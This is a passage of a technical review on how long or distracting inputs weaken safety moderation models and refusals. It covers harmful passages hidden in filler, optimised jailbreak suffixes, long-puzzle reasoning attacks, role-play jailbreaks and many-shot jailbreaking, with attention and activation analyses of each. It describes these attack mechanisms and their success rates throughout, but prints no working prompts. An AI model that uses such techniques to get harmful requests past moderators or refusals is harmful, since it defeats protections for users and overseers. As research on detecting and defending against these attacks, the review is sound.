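Chen and colleagues measured how much of the decision token's attention went to the harmful passage, the filler and the template, which includes the first token and the system prompt. They averaged each share over all heads and layers. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the passage's share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model. The filler's share rose steadily, while the template's share fell slightly in most models.

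So the attention went to the filler, though it could have gone to the template. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that when language models invented an answer instead of finding it in a long text, their retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token.

A three- to fivefold fall is mild, given that the inputs grew 128-fold. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word input and 0.3% of a 32,768-word one, so if every word drew equal attention, the passage's share would also fall 128-fold. For it to fall only 3.0 to 5.1 times, the passage would need a lead of about 4.4 to 5.1 in the earlier formula, which means each of its tokens would draw as much attention as 80 to 160 filler tokens. In the Gemma models discussed earlier, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged less than 6 per head, so it is unlikely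 that every head gives the passage that large a lead over ordinary prose. More likely, some heads favor the passage strongly and most barely favor it.

Attention sinks could also make the average drop in attention to the passage look small, because filler barely changes the passage's share in heads that attend mainly to the template. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at individual heads.

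### From output scores to verdicts

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Chen and colleagues calculated a margin at the decision token by subtracting the logit for "safe" from the logit for "unsafe", using each model's own words for the two labels. A positive margin means "unsafe" scored higher. If all other tokens have negligible probability, a margin of 3 gives "unsafe" a probability of 95%, a margin of 0 gives 50%, and a margin of −1 gives 27%.

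Margins on unsafe inputs were lower at 32,768 words than at 256 in all six models, and in several models many fell below zero. The models should miss borderline passages first, because losing 4 points of margin changes the label of a passage that started at 2 but not of one that started at 6.

A model's margins on unsafe inputs can fall even if it hasn't become worse at recognizing harm, because most of the benchmark's models lean towards "safe" on long inputs. That lean would lower the margin on harmless inputs too, so comparing margins on the benchmark's 12,800 safe inputs with those on its unsafe inputs would show how much of the fall is specific to harm. The margin also covers only the two label tokens, so it doesn't reflect invalid outputs.

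When copies of the harmful passage filled the input instead, margins stayed level or rose slightly in most of the six models. Average recall in this control fell by 18 points across the 13 models, although Chen and colleagues summarize it as showing no dilution, no compressed margin and no drop in recall. Either the six models lost much less recall than the others, or some of the misses don't show up in the margin.

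### What the correlations can establish

Attention, margin and recall all change with length, which could by itself make them correlate. To check for this, Chen and colleagues averaged each quantity for each of the six models at each of eight lengths, giving 48 data points. They then removed the part of each quantity that the logarithm of length predicts and correlated what was left.

| Pair | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for length |
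|---|---|---|
| Attention to the passage and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and unsafe recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention to the passage and unsafe recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The three adjusted correlations imply that attention and recall would be almost uncorrelated (about 0.05) if the margin were also held constant. This is expected if attention affects recall only through the margin. But the margin largely determines the verdict, so almost anything that made a model miss harmful passages would produce the same pattern. The correlation of 0.65 between attention and margin is more informative.

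Even that correlation could arise without attention having any effect. The 48 points come from only six models, and controlling for length doesn't remove lasting differences between them. Better training might make one model attend more to harmful text and also score it as more harmful, at every length. The reported p-values, all below 0.0001, are also too low, because the eight measurements of each model aren't independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some other variable could be responsible and call the result "mediation consistency", not strict causality.

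Liu's retrieval study compared attention with errors trial by trial within each model, so differences between models did not affect the comparison. Doing the same analysis on individual harmful passages would be a better test here.

### The heads that pick out the passage

Attention to the passage is concentrated in a minority of heads. At 256 words, the 5% of heads that gave it the most attention supplied 28% to 52% of the total, depending on the model. In LlamaGuard3, 5% is about 51 of 1,024 heads. The top 10% supplied 44% to 71%, and no single head supplied more than 2.8%.

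A head can give a passage plenty of attention without singling it out, simply because it attends broadly to all the text. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated a selectivity ratio for each head:

σ = (attention to the passage ÷ passage tokens) / (attention to the filler ÷ filler tokens).

Suppose an attention head gives 10% of its weight to a 100-token passage and 50% to 10,000 tokens of filler. Each passage token gets 0.1% on average and each filler token gets 0.005%, so σ, the ratio of the two, is 20. If the head treated passage and filler tokens alike, σ would be 1. When scores are uniform within the passage and within the filler, σ equals e^d, where d is the passage's score minus the filler's, so a σ of 20 means a difference of about 3. Attention to the template cancels out of the ratio, which resolves the ambiguity in the average.

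Chen and colleagues then looked for heads that stay selective at every length. They ranked all the heads in a model by σ at each of the eight lengths, with rank 1 the most selective, and gave each head a stability score:

S = the average over the eight lengths of (1 − rank ÷ number of heads).

A head that ranks near the top at every length scores close to 1, and one that always ranks in the middle scores 0.5. The top 5% of heads by this score were labeled "guard-specialized retrieval heads". Most lie between 40% and 70% of the way through the model, or roughly layers 13 to 22 of 32. This location is plausible because earlier layers would first have to extract the passage's meaning.

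These may not be the heads that supply 28% to 52% of the attention, because Chen and colleagues identified that group by the amount of attention at one length, not by selectivity. A head with a high σ may also contribute little. It could give 99.9% of its weight to the first token and still have a high σ if most of the remaining 0.1% went to the passage.

Wu and colleagues originally identified retrieval heads by looking for copying, where a head attends most to a token in the inserted passage as the model writes that same token. Moderation models usually output a label instead of copying text, so this method doesn't suit them. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the method can also miss heads that retrieve by meaning.

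Selectivity has its own weakness, because a harmful request differs from encyclopedia prose in many other ways. It might be in the second person or contain a command, for example, so the same heads might also pick out a harmless request for a recipe. Repeating the measurement with safe passages would test whether these heads respond to harm or just to text that looks out of place.

### What moderation training changes

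To find out where these heads come from, Chen and colleagues gave the same inputs to the general-purpose models on which the six moderation models were built. At 32,768 words, the ranking of heads by attention to the passage was similar in each moderation model and its general-purpose counterpart, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.96. But the top 5% of heads accounted for 8 to 20 percentage points more of that attention in the moderation models.

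Each model's own top heads also gave the passage more attention after moderation training:

| Model | Attention from the base model's top heads, 32,768 words | Attention from the moderation model's top heads, 32,768 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-7B | 5.7% | 14.7% | 50.3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 3.1% | 13.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 3.6% | 10.9% | 33.5% |
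| LlamaGuard3-8B | 1.8% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 1.7% | 3.9% | 25.1% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 1.8% | 3.2% | 16.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that moderation training strengthens existing retrieval heads and doesn't create new ones. This fits an earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that the retrieval scores of base models and their fine-tuned versions correlated above 0.8.

The conclusion is less convincing for YuFeng-XGuard and LlamaGuard3. Chen and colleagues report the overlap between the base and moderation heads, calculated as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, as 0.09 for YuFeng-XGuard and 0.13 for LlamaGuard3. If the groups are the same size, less than a quarter of the base model's top heads were still top heads after training. The correlation across more than a thousand heads can be high even when the top few dozen change substantially.

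Attention doesn't determine recall on its own. LlamaGuard3's top heads gave harmful passages more than twice as much attention as NemotronGuardV2's did, yet LlamaGuard3 caught fewer of them. Both models started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Hiding the filler

Chen and colleagues also changed the models' attention directly, using unsafe inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words. In one condition, they hid the filler, leaving only the harmful passage and the template visible. In another, they hid the passage and left an equal number of filler tokens visible.

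| Visible text | Share of inputs labelled unsafe |
|---|---|
| Passage and all the filler | 47.8% |
| Passage only | 70.2% |
| Filler only, equal in length to the passage | 24.0% |

Hiding the filler raised the models' detection of the same passage by about 22 points, which is good evidence that the filler causes many of the misses.

The 24.0% is a false-alarm rate, because that condition contained no harmful passage. It is surprisingly high for Wikipedia text that had already passed several moderation models. In a separate test, the same six models raised false alarms on 16.9% of safe inputs. Hiding most of an input may itself confuse some models. If about 24% of inputs would get an "unsafe" verdict whatever the passage contained, the passage accounts for about 24 points of the 47.8% and 46 points of the 70.2%, and hiding the filler roughly doubles the detection that depends on the passage.

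The filler-only condition in Chen and colleagues' study removes the harmful evidence, so it can't show whether a shorter input makes that evidence easier to detect. It shows only that models don't label a fragment unsafe merely because it is short. Chen and colleagues nevertheless infer from it that recall recovered because the harmful evidence remained, not because the input became shorter. Testing the effect of length would require keeping the harmful passage and replacing the filler with an equal amount of material that draws almost no attention.

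Hiding text can also lower accuracy. Liu hid neutral filler from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct but kept the remaining tokens at their original positions. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96% to 99% with the filler visible and 48% to 54% with it hidden. Liu suggests that the model had never seen such long gaps between positions in training. If Chen and colleagues' method left similar gaps, the passage-only result of 70.2% understates how much the filler hurts performance.

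The 47.8% baseline also looks high compared with the main benchmark, where the same six models averaged 53% at 4,096 words, 40% at 16,384 and 29% at 32,768. The attention experiments probably used a different sample or a different way of reading the verdict, so their results are best compared with one another.

### Amplifying attention

The second experiment left all the text visible. In the selected 5% of heads, Chen and colleagues multiplied the decision token's attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the weights so that they again summed to 1. A weight of a becomes

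αa / (1 + (α − 1)a),

where α is the multiplier. With α = 8, a head that gave the passage 10% of its attention now gives it 47%.

| Multiplier | Change in unsafe recall, selected heads |
|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 points |
| 4 | +3.8 points |
| 8 | +6.4 points |

Recall rose with the multiplier in all six models. The same change to an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. This is the best evidence in *LongGuard* that attention in particular heads affects the verdict, because only the attention weights changed.

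The comparison with random heads isn't quite fair, however. Random heads usually give the passage little attention, and multiplying a share of, say, 0.5% by 8 yields only about 4%. The selected heads may have had a larger effect just because the experiment moved more attention in them. A better control would raise the passage's share of attention to the same level in both groups. It would also help to amplify attention to harmless passages, to check that the change improves detection and doesn't just produce more "unsafe" verdicts.

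The main problem for a simple dilution account is that amplification recovered only 6.4 points, less than a third of what hiding the filler recovered. A multiplier of 8 should have restored most or all of the selected heads' lost attention to the passage. Average attention to the passage had fallen by a factor of only 3.0 to 5.1, and attention in the top heads probably fell by a similar factor, since the top 5% of heads supplied a similar share of the passage's attention at 256 words (28% to 52%) and at 32,768 words (34% to 51%). At the longest length, a multiplier of 8 would raise the top heads' attention to the passage from 3%–15% to roughly 21%–58%.

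### Where the rest of the loss might arise

Some of it may arise in the other 95% of heads, which the experiment did not change and which supply about half or more of the attention to the passage. Some of these heads may even worsen performance. *SEAL* (2025) found heads whose removal improved accuracy on a retrieval task with 31,000-token inputs. Reducing those heads' output by a tenth raised accuracy from 32% to 56%. If moderation models have similar heads, strengthening other heads' attention to the passage may do little while these continue to pass on the filler's content.

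The heads that find the passage may also differ from those that decide the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) studied moderation models that write a rationale before their verdict, and found that partly different heads influence the two steps. Chen and colleagues selected heads by what they attend to, whereas Zhou and colleagues found safety heads by disabling them. Wu and colleagues identified retrieval heads by how they copy text from the input, then disabled the top 50. Scores on a retrieval test fell below 50 in every model, while disabling random heads did much less damage. Chen and colleagues don't report disabling the heads they selected, so it isn't known whether a moderation model needs those heads even for short inputs.

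A token's attention weight also doesn't determine how much useful information it contributes. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in small models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with little or no overall benefit. Those tokens aren't evidence in the way a harmful passage is, so the result is only a reason to be cautious about treating average attention as a cause. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Replacing the near-zero value of a heavily attended first token with an ordinary value sharply increased a model's errors, although the attention weights stayed the same. In a moderation model, filler before a harmful passage could likewise change the information in the passage's tokens, and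 increasing their attention weight would then amplify a poorer signal.

Alternatively, the model may register the harm at the passage but not use it in the verdict. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, a preliminary draft, report a similar effect in financial analysis. A paragraph about a risk raised their main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points in a 2,000-token company filing. By 32,000 tokens, its effect was no larger than that of neutral text. Yet even at 128,000 tokens, the model could retrieve the facts for all 12 companies, and its activations at the paragraph still encoded the risk.

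That model carries information forward through both attention and a running summary of what it has read. Erasing the paragraph from the summary removed about two thirds of the paragraph's influence, even though attention could still reach the original words. The six moderation models have no such summary, but tokens after the passage could relay its meaning in a similar way. Chen and colleagues amplified only the decision token's attention, which would not have repaired any loss between the passage and those later tokens.

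Work on probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, also suggests that a harm signal can remain at individual tokens in a long input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. On long inputs, probes that used the highest-scoring token were more accurate than those that averaged over the tokens. Averaging has the same weakness as diluted attention, because a small harmful part contributes little to the result. Applying such a probe to the harmful passage's tokens in the six moderation models could show whether they still recognize the harm when they answer "safe".

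## Does attention to the request fall inside chat and reasoning models?

Attention to a harmful request falls in the chat and reasoning models that researchers have examined, often as refusals disappear. But the clearest falls look more like distraction than dilution, since they don't come from longer inputs. One occurs when a short string after the request is reworded but stays the same length, and another appears in a measure that simple dilution can't affect. The main study of long reasoning doesn't test whether restoring the lost attention would make a model refuse again.

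### A string of fixed length

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) tracked attention in four open chat models from 2023 and 2024 under several kinds of automated attack, using 100 harmful requests. Their measure, the attention rate, is the attention a request receives with the attack's text around it, divided by the attention it receives alone. A rate of 0.5 means the request has lost half its attention.

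One of the attacks adds a 60-token string to the request and adjusts the string until the model complies. In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 as the string was adjusted. The string stayed at 60 tokens, so dilution can't explain this fall, though it could explain the initial loss, because even an arbitrary string takes some attention weight from the request.

As a rough estimate, if a single head behaved like the median, the string would get a quarter as much attention as everything else the head reads at a rate of 0.8, and 2.3 times as much at a rate of 0.3. Relative to everything else, each token of the string would then get about nine times as much attention as before, which requires match scores about 2.2 higher. To get the same result by dilution, an attacker would need about 560 tokens of the original kind. This estimate assumes that the reading token's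 query stays the same. If the string also changed the query, smaller changes in its own scores would be enough.

The attention rate also fell in attacks that rewrite the whole prompt and in many-shot jailbreaking. To test the link with attack success, Hu and colleagues masked more and more of the text that attacks had added. Attention to the request recovered, and the attacks succeeded less often. Two existing defences that alter the prompt, SmoothLLM and Token Highlighter, also raised attention to the request, and they worked better the more they raised it.

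These results link reduced attention to the request with fewer refusals, but they don't show which part of the change matters, because masking an attack's text both restores attention to the request and removes any instructions the text contained.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how optimised jailbreak strings work, mainly in Gemma2-2B-it, a 2024 model. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked attention to the string from one part of the input or reply at a time. The attacks almost always failed when the template tokens just before the reply could no longer attend to the string. Blocking attention from other positions only occasionally made them fail.

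The reverse test used 300 pairs of prompts, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. So most of the string's effect occurs at the decision token and the few template tokens next to it.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also calculated how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the decision token, taking into account the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Optimised strings contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. In successful attacks, the request itself contributed very little.

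Finally, they reduced the largest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B-it | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 60% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60% | 24% |

Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by about 2 points at most. The experiment is strong evidence that attention to distracting text can defeat refusal, because the prompts stayed the same and only the strongest attention links changed. However, the change reduced attention to the string without shifting it to the request. The models may have refused again because the string no longer pushed them towards a helpful answer, not because they processed the request better. The inputs were also short, so the experiment doesn't show what thousands of words of filler would do.

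*Feint and Attack* (2025) also found lower attention to harmful content when attacks succeeded, in single-turn prompts. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting*, by Du, Mo and colleagues (2025), found the same pattern in five-turn conversations. However, both papers measured attention while the model was writing its reply, so the difference may arise because a model that refuses attends to the harmful words as it explains what it is refusing.

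### More reasoning, more compliance

Reasoning models offer a better test of dilution, because they can write thousands of tokens between reading a request and answering it. In a pilot experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, which appeared in October 2025 and which Zhao, Fu and colleagues later revised, the open model s1-32B complied with more harmful requests the longer it reasoned:

| Reasoning | Compliance with harmful requests |
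|---|---|
| Minimal | 27% |
| Natural | 51% |
| Extended | 80% |

Dilution predicts this order, but so do other explanations. More reasoning gives a model more chances to generate a justification for answering. It may also lead to a more complete answer, which a judge is more likely to count as compliance.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) links empty reasoning sections to refusal and identifies attention heads that focus strongly on them when a model processes a harmful request. If s1-32B has similar heads and the minimal condition leaves its reasoning section nearly empty, this could partly explain the low figure of 27% in that condition, but not the rise from 51% to 80%.

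The full attack, with its long harmless puzzle, succeeded on 94% to 100% of harmful requests in four commercial models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The puzzle could have diluted attention, distracted the models or done both, and these success rates don't show which.

In a test of GPT-5-mini, another 2025 model, attack success neither rose nor fell steadily as the user-adjustable setting for reasoning effort increased. If longer reasoning diluted attention to the request and nothing else changed, attack success should have kept rising. But the setting is only a rough guide to reasoning length, and with more effort the model may also assess the request more carefully, which could partly offset the dilution.

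### The refusal signal during a long puzzle

Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured the refusal signal, the activity along the refusal direction, in Qwen3-14B. They gave the model a puzzle followed by a request and let it write up to 47,000 tokens of puzzle reasoning. They then cut material from the middle of that reasoning to make shorter versions, the shortest 1,000 tokens long, and measured the signal at the last token of each version.

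As the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the signal weakened for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed a smaller decline between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, the longest input the team's hardware allowed.

Cutting from the middle is a good design choice because it keeps the prompt and the end of the reasoning the same in every version, so the last token is always the same word in the same immediate context. Harmless requests gave a different result, so length didn't simply lower every reading by the same amount.

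This doesn't show that the loss is specific to harm. Harmless requests produce little refusal signal even without a long puzzle, so their signal can't fall much. If a long puzzle gradually moved the model into the same "solving a puzzle" state whatever the request was, the signal would fall for harmful requests and stay low for harmless ones, as observed. The longest version also exceeds the 32,768 tokens that Qwen3-14B can handle without special extension, so part of the decline at that length may have a different cause.

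A bigger problem is that the signal was measured before the model returned to the request. In a full run, Qwen3-14B finished the puzzle, reasoned separately about the request, and then replied. The shortened texts stop at the end of the puzzle reasoning, so the weaker signal might recover once the model turns to the request. Measuring it again at the first token of the reply would show whether it does.

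That later stretch of reasoning may matter a lot. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a 2025 reasoning model, away from refusal. The effect depended on what happened to the model's written reasoning:

| Written reasoning | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning kept | 39% |
| Reasoning removed | 70% |
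| New reasoning written under steering | 94% |

Reasoning that leads towards refusal can keep a model refusing even when its internal refusal signal is weak. Conversely, when Yang and colleagues stopped steering but kept the new reasoning, the text alone preserved 48% of the effect. A weaker signal at a single token may therefore change the outcome less in a reasoning model than in an ordinary chat model, unless it also changes what the model writes next.

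*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on the signal alone. Removing the refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning problems by 5% to 30%, so the intervention affects more than refusal. The direction in Qwen3-14B may be more specific to refusal than most, since removing it had such a large effect on harmful requests.

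### What the attention ratio can detect

Zhao, Fu and colleagues also measured attention directly in Qwen3-14B. They divided the attention on the harmful request by the attention on the puzzle's text in the prompt, and this ratio fell as the reasoning got longer. In one set of measurements, it fell about 17%, from 0.190 at 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 at 4,000. Most of the change occurred in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40.

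They interpret the falling ratio as refusal dilution. A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests that the ratio can't show this. Let H be the tokens of the harmful request, P the tokens of the puzzle prompt, and Z the sum of e^(s) over every token that a head can read. For one head at one reading token,

ratio = (Σ_H e^(sₜ) / Z) ÷ (Σ_P e^(sₜ) / Z) = Σ_H e^(sₜ) ÷ Σ_P e^(sₜ)

= (n_H / n_P) · e^(s_H − s_P), if scores are uniform within each part.

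Extra reasoning dilutes attention by adding terms to Z, but Z cancels in the ratio between attention to the request and attention to the puzzle. The token counts n_H and n_P don't change either. Simple dilution would therefore reduce attention to both by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

The ratio can fall only if the request's scores drop relative to the puzzle's, and a change from 0.190 to 0.158 requires a relative drop of about 0.18. The length of the reasoning doesn't change the content of either part's keys, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. That leaves two possible causes inside the head. The reading token's query may have changed to match the puzzle better, as one would expect while the model is solving it. Alternatively, the greater distance from the prompt may have lowered the two scores by different amounts through the model's rotary encodings.

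The first cause is distraction, and the second is an effect of length other than dilution. A purely positional effect would probably also appear in early layers, so the concentration in layers 15 to 35 is weak evidence for a changed query.

The calculation has one important limit, which is that it applies to a single head. If researchers average attention over heads before dividing, dilution can lower the ratio without changing it in any head. In this invented example, head A attends to the request and the puzzle equally and dilutes easily, while head B favors the puzzle and resists dilution:

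| | Head A: request / puzzle | Head B: request / puzzle | Ratio after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 10% / 10% | 2% / 40% | 0.24 |
| Long reasoning | 2.5% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 30% | 0.12 |

The averaged ratio halves, although the ratio stays at 1 in head A and 0.05 in head B. Averaging alone can't explain the drop in Qwen3-14B, because the ratio also fell within individual heads, such as two in layer 30.

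Dilution could also act indirectly. If filler weakens the request's influence in early layers, the last token will carry less information about the request into later layers, and its queries there may match the request less well. Dilution in an earlier head would then show up as distraction in a later one. The algebra rules out dilution as the direct cause of a falling ratio in a given head, but the ratio could still fall because of dilution in earlier layers.

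A direct test for dilution would track the request's share of all attention in each head as the reasoning grows. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* comes closest, with ten examples of successful attacks. When the model began its harmful reply, most of its attention went to the harmless reasoning and little to the request. But the reasoning made up most of the text, so almost any head would probably show this pattern, and the examples include no refusals for comparison.

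A model that pays little attention to the original request may still be tracking the harm. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared 42 successful attacks on reasoning models with 58 failed ones. In the successful attacks, harmful words in the prompt received less attention, but harmful words in the model's reasoning received more. The model may have restated the request and then worked from its restatement. A ratio that covers only the prompt would not include attention to that restatement.

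### Do the affected heads cause the failure?

Zhao, Fu and colleagues next tested whether the heads with falling ratios matter for refusal. They selected the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 of Qwen3-14B whose ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew longer. Removing some of these heads weakened the refusal signal more than removing the same number of random heads, and removing heads from layers 15 to 23 weakened it more than removing heads from later layers.

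This is informative because the heads were chosen by how their attention changes with length, not by their effect on refusal. It means that some heads that attend less to the request during long reasoning also help produce the refusal signal.

They also conclude that the attack works by undermining these heads, but the experiment can't establish that. Removing the heads shows that the model needs them, but it doesn't show that the attack succeeds by weakening them. Removal deletes everything a head contributes, while the longer reasoning changed its attention ratio by a modest amount. A head can be essential and still work well enough after a loss of that size.

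The larger effect of removing earlier heads is also weaker evidence than it looks for Zhao, Fu and colleagues' view that dilution begins before the model reaches its decision. An earlier head passes its output through more of the network, so removing it can disturb more of what follows, whatever its role. The researchers also measured the refusal signal, not whether the model refused.

A test that restores attention to the request and measures refusal is still missing. Researchers could keep a long stretch of reasoning unchanged and raise the selected heads' attention to the request back to the level it had after 1,000 tokens. If the model then refused again but still answered harmless requests, and the same change in random heads had little effect, lost attention in those heads would be a cause of the failure. If the model still complied, the falling ratio would probably be a side effect.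 Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on moderation models and recovered only a small part of the lost recall, so restoring attention may not restore refusal in a reasoning model.

An experiment on role-play comes close in some respects. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) added a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions around harmful requests and around harmless requests on the same topics. They measured how far apart the two kinds of request were inside the model, on a scale where 1 is the difference without role-play and 0 is no difference.

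When role-play stopped three open models from 2024 from refusing, this difference in their later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens before the reply. When the models refused despite the role-play, the difference at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Apparently, the models still encoded the request as harmful, but less of that information reached the point that determined the reply.

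The team then looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each request with and without the scenario, and copied the output of three heads in one layer from the run without the scenario into the run with it. This reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points, while copying the outputs of random groups of heads had no comparable effect. The reverse swap raised compliance by 20.5 points. A few heads can therefore carry much of the effect of surrounding text on refusal.

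Chowdhury and colleagues didn't set out to test dilution, and their role-play prompts are far shorter than 47,000 tokens of reasoning. They also replaced the heads' whole output, so the recovery could come from where the heads attended or from the information retrieved there. Copying only the attention weights and leaving the values unchanged would separate these two explanations.

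## How does this differ from learning to comply from examples?

Many-shot jailbreaking also uses a long context to make models comply with harmful requests, but the usual explanation is learning from examples rather than lost attention. The context contains many example dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. Attention dilution predicts that harmless filler would also increase compliance, but learning from examples does not, because filler has no such pattern to continue. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because adding examples also makes the input longer, and because a model has to attend to examples to learn from them.

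### The power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues introduced the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) explains that the attack relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a behaviour from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. A model that reads enough English sentences paired with French ones will translate the next sentence. Similarly, it may answer a harmful question after reading enough harmful questions paired with answers.

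Anil and colleagues measured the effect with negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful reply. A lower value means that the reply is more likely. Across several models and types of jailbreak, NLL fell as a power law in the number of examples, n:

NLL(n) ≈ C · n^(−α),

where C and α are constants for a given model and task. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* found the same relationship in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model.

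A smooth power law can look like a sudden failure. Suppose α is 0.5, so NLL halves each time the number of examples quadruples. If a short harmful reply has an NLL of 8 after 4 examples, its probability is 0.03% at that point, 2% after 16 examples, 14% after 64 and 37% after 256. Someone who tested only up to 16 examples might conclude that the model was safe.

The power law fits the learning explanation because ordinary in-context learning improves in a similar way as examples accumulate, but it is weak evidence about refusal. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, point out that negative log-likelihood (NLL) tends to fall with longer contexts in general. In their test of Llama-3.1-8B, NLL fell steadily while the attack success rate stayed close to zero for most numbers of examples.

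Later measurements of attack success also vary a lot between models. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks with 32 to 256 examples. As the number of examples increased, success against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, but success against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples. Attacks on two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, succeeded only 10.7% and 12.1% of the time with 256 examples.

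### How examples could teach compliance

In one account, the model weighs hypotheses about the text it is reading. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. They derive a scaling law that predicts accuracy about as well as existing ones. They also used fine-tuning to suppress unwanted behaviours in small models, then tried to bring those behaviours back with examples.

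A simplified version with two hypotheses shows the idea. Suppose safety training leaves a model with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the assistant in the text is one that complies with harmful requests. Suppose also that each compliant example is twice as likely if the assistant is of that kind. After n examples, the odds are

2^n to 10,000.

The probability of a compliant assistant is about 9% after 10 examples and 99% after 20. An example in which the assistant refuses would lower this probability, but a page of encyclopedia text would not change it, because the text is equally likely whether or not the assistant is compliant.

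Chen, Zhang and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which the examples act like temporary fine-tuning. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared the activations at the last token with those for short harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the activations lay among those for harmful prompts. They moved towards the harmless side each time the number of examples doubled, and were clearly on that side with 16 examples.

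Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack does more than distract attention. The drift is real but doesn't establish this, because they report no comparison with harmless text of the same length, which could also weaken the harm signal step by step. That comparison matters because, in Ronchetti's work on kNNGuard, activations at the last token shifted as inputs grew, whether or not the content was harmful.

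Their mathematical argument has a similar gap. They define the activation after N examples as the activation of a model fine-tuned on those examples, then approximate the difference from the original model. This shows what would happen if examples acted like fine-tuning, but relies on earlier theoretical work for the claim that they do. The resulting formula also averages the effect of the N examples, so with a fixed step size, 16 similar examples would move the activation no further than one would, which doesn't match the experimental result.

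### Where the predictions differ

Both versions of the learning account make the same broad predictions, and these differ from those of dilution:

| Change to the context | If dilution is the cause | If learning is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add harmless prose | Harm recognition weakens | No change |
| Add harmful requests with compliant answers | Recognition gets easier, because more of the text is harmful | Compliance rises |
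| Fit more, shorter examples into the same length | Little change | Compliance rises |
| Replace the compliant answers with refusals | Little change | Compliance falls |

The prediction about added harmful requests depends on what the attention heads respond to. Hundreds of harmful examples increase the harmful share of the text but reduce the final request's share. Heads that respond to harm in general should still have plenty to respond to, but those that have to find the final request could miss it among the other requests.

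The most useful test is to replace the compliant answers in the examples with refusals, because the two explanations predict different effects. Refusals contain less harmful material than compliant answers, so the swap slightly lowers the harmful share of the context. If dilution is the cause, harm recognition should stay the same or get slightly worse, but if the model is learning to comply from the examples, it should refuse more after the swap.

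### Adding one refusal

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a small version of this as a defence. They added one harmful request, followed by a refusal, to the attack prompts and varied where it appeared. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HarmBench requests. In the escalating conversations, the attacker works up to a harmful request over several turns, without a large set of examples.

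| Position of the refusal | Attack success, many-shot | Attack success, escalating conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle of the context | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

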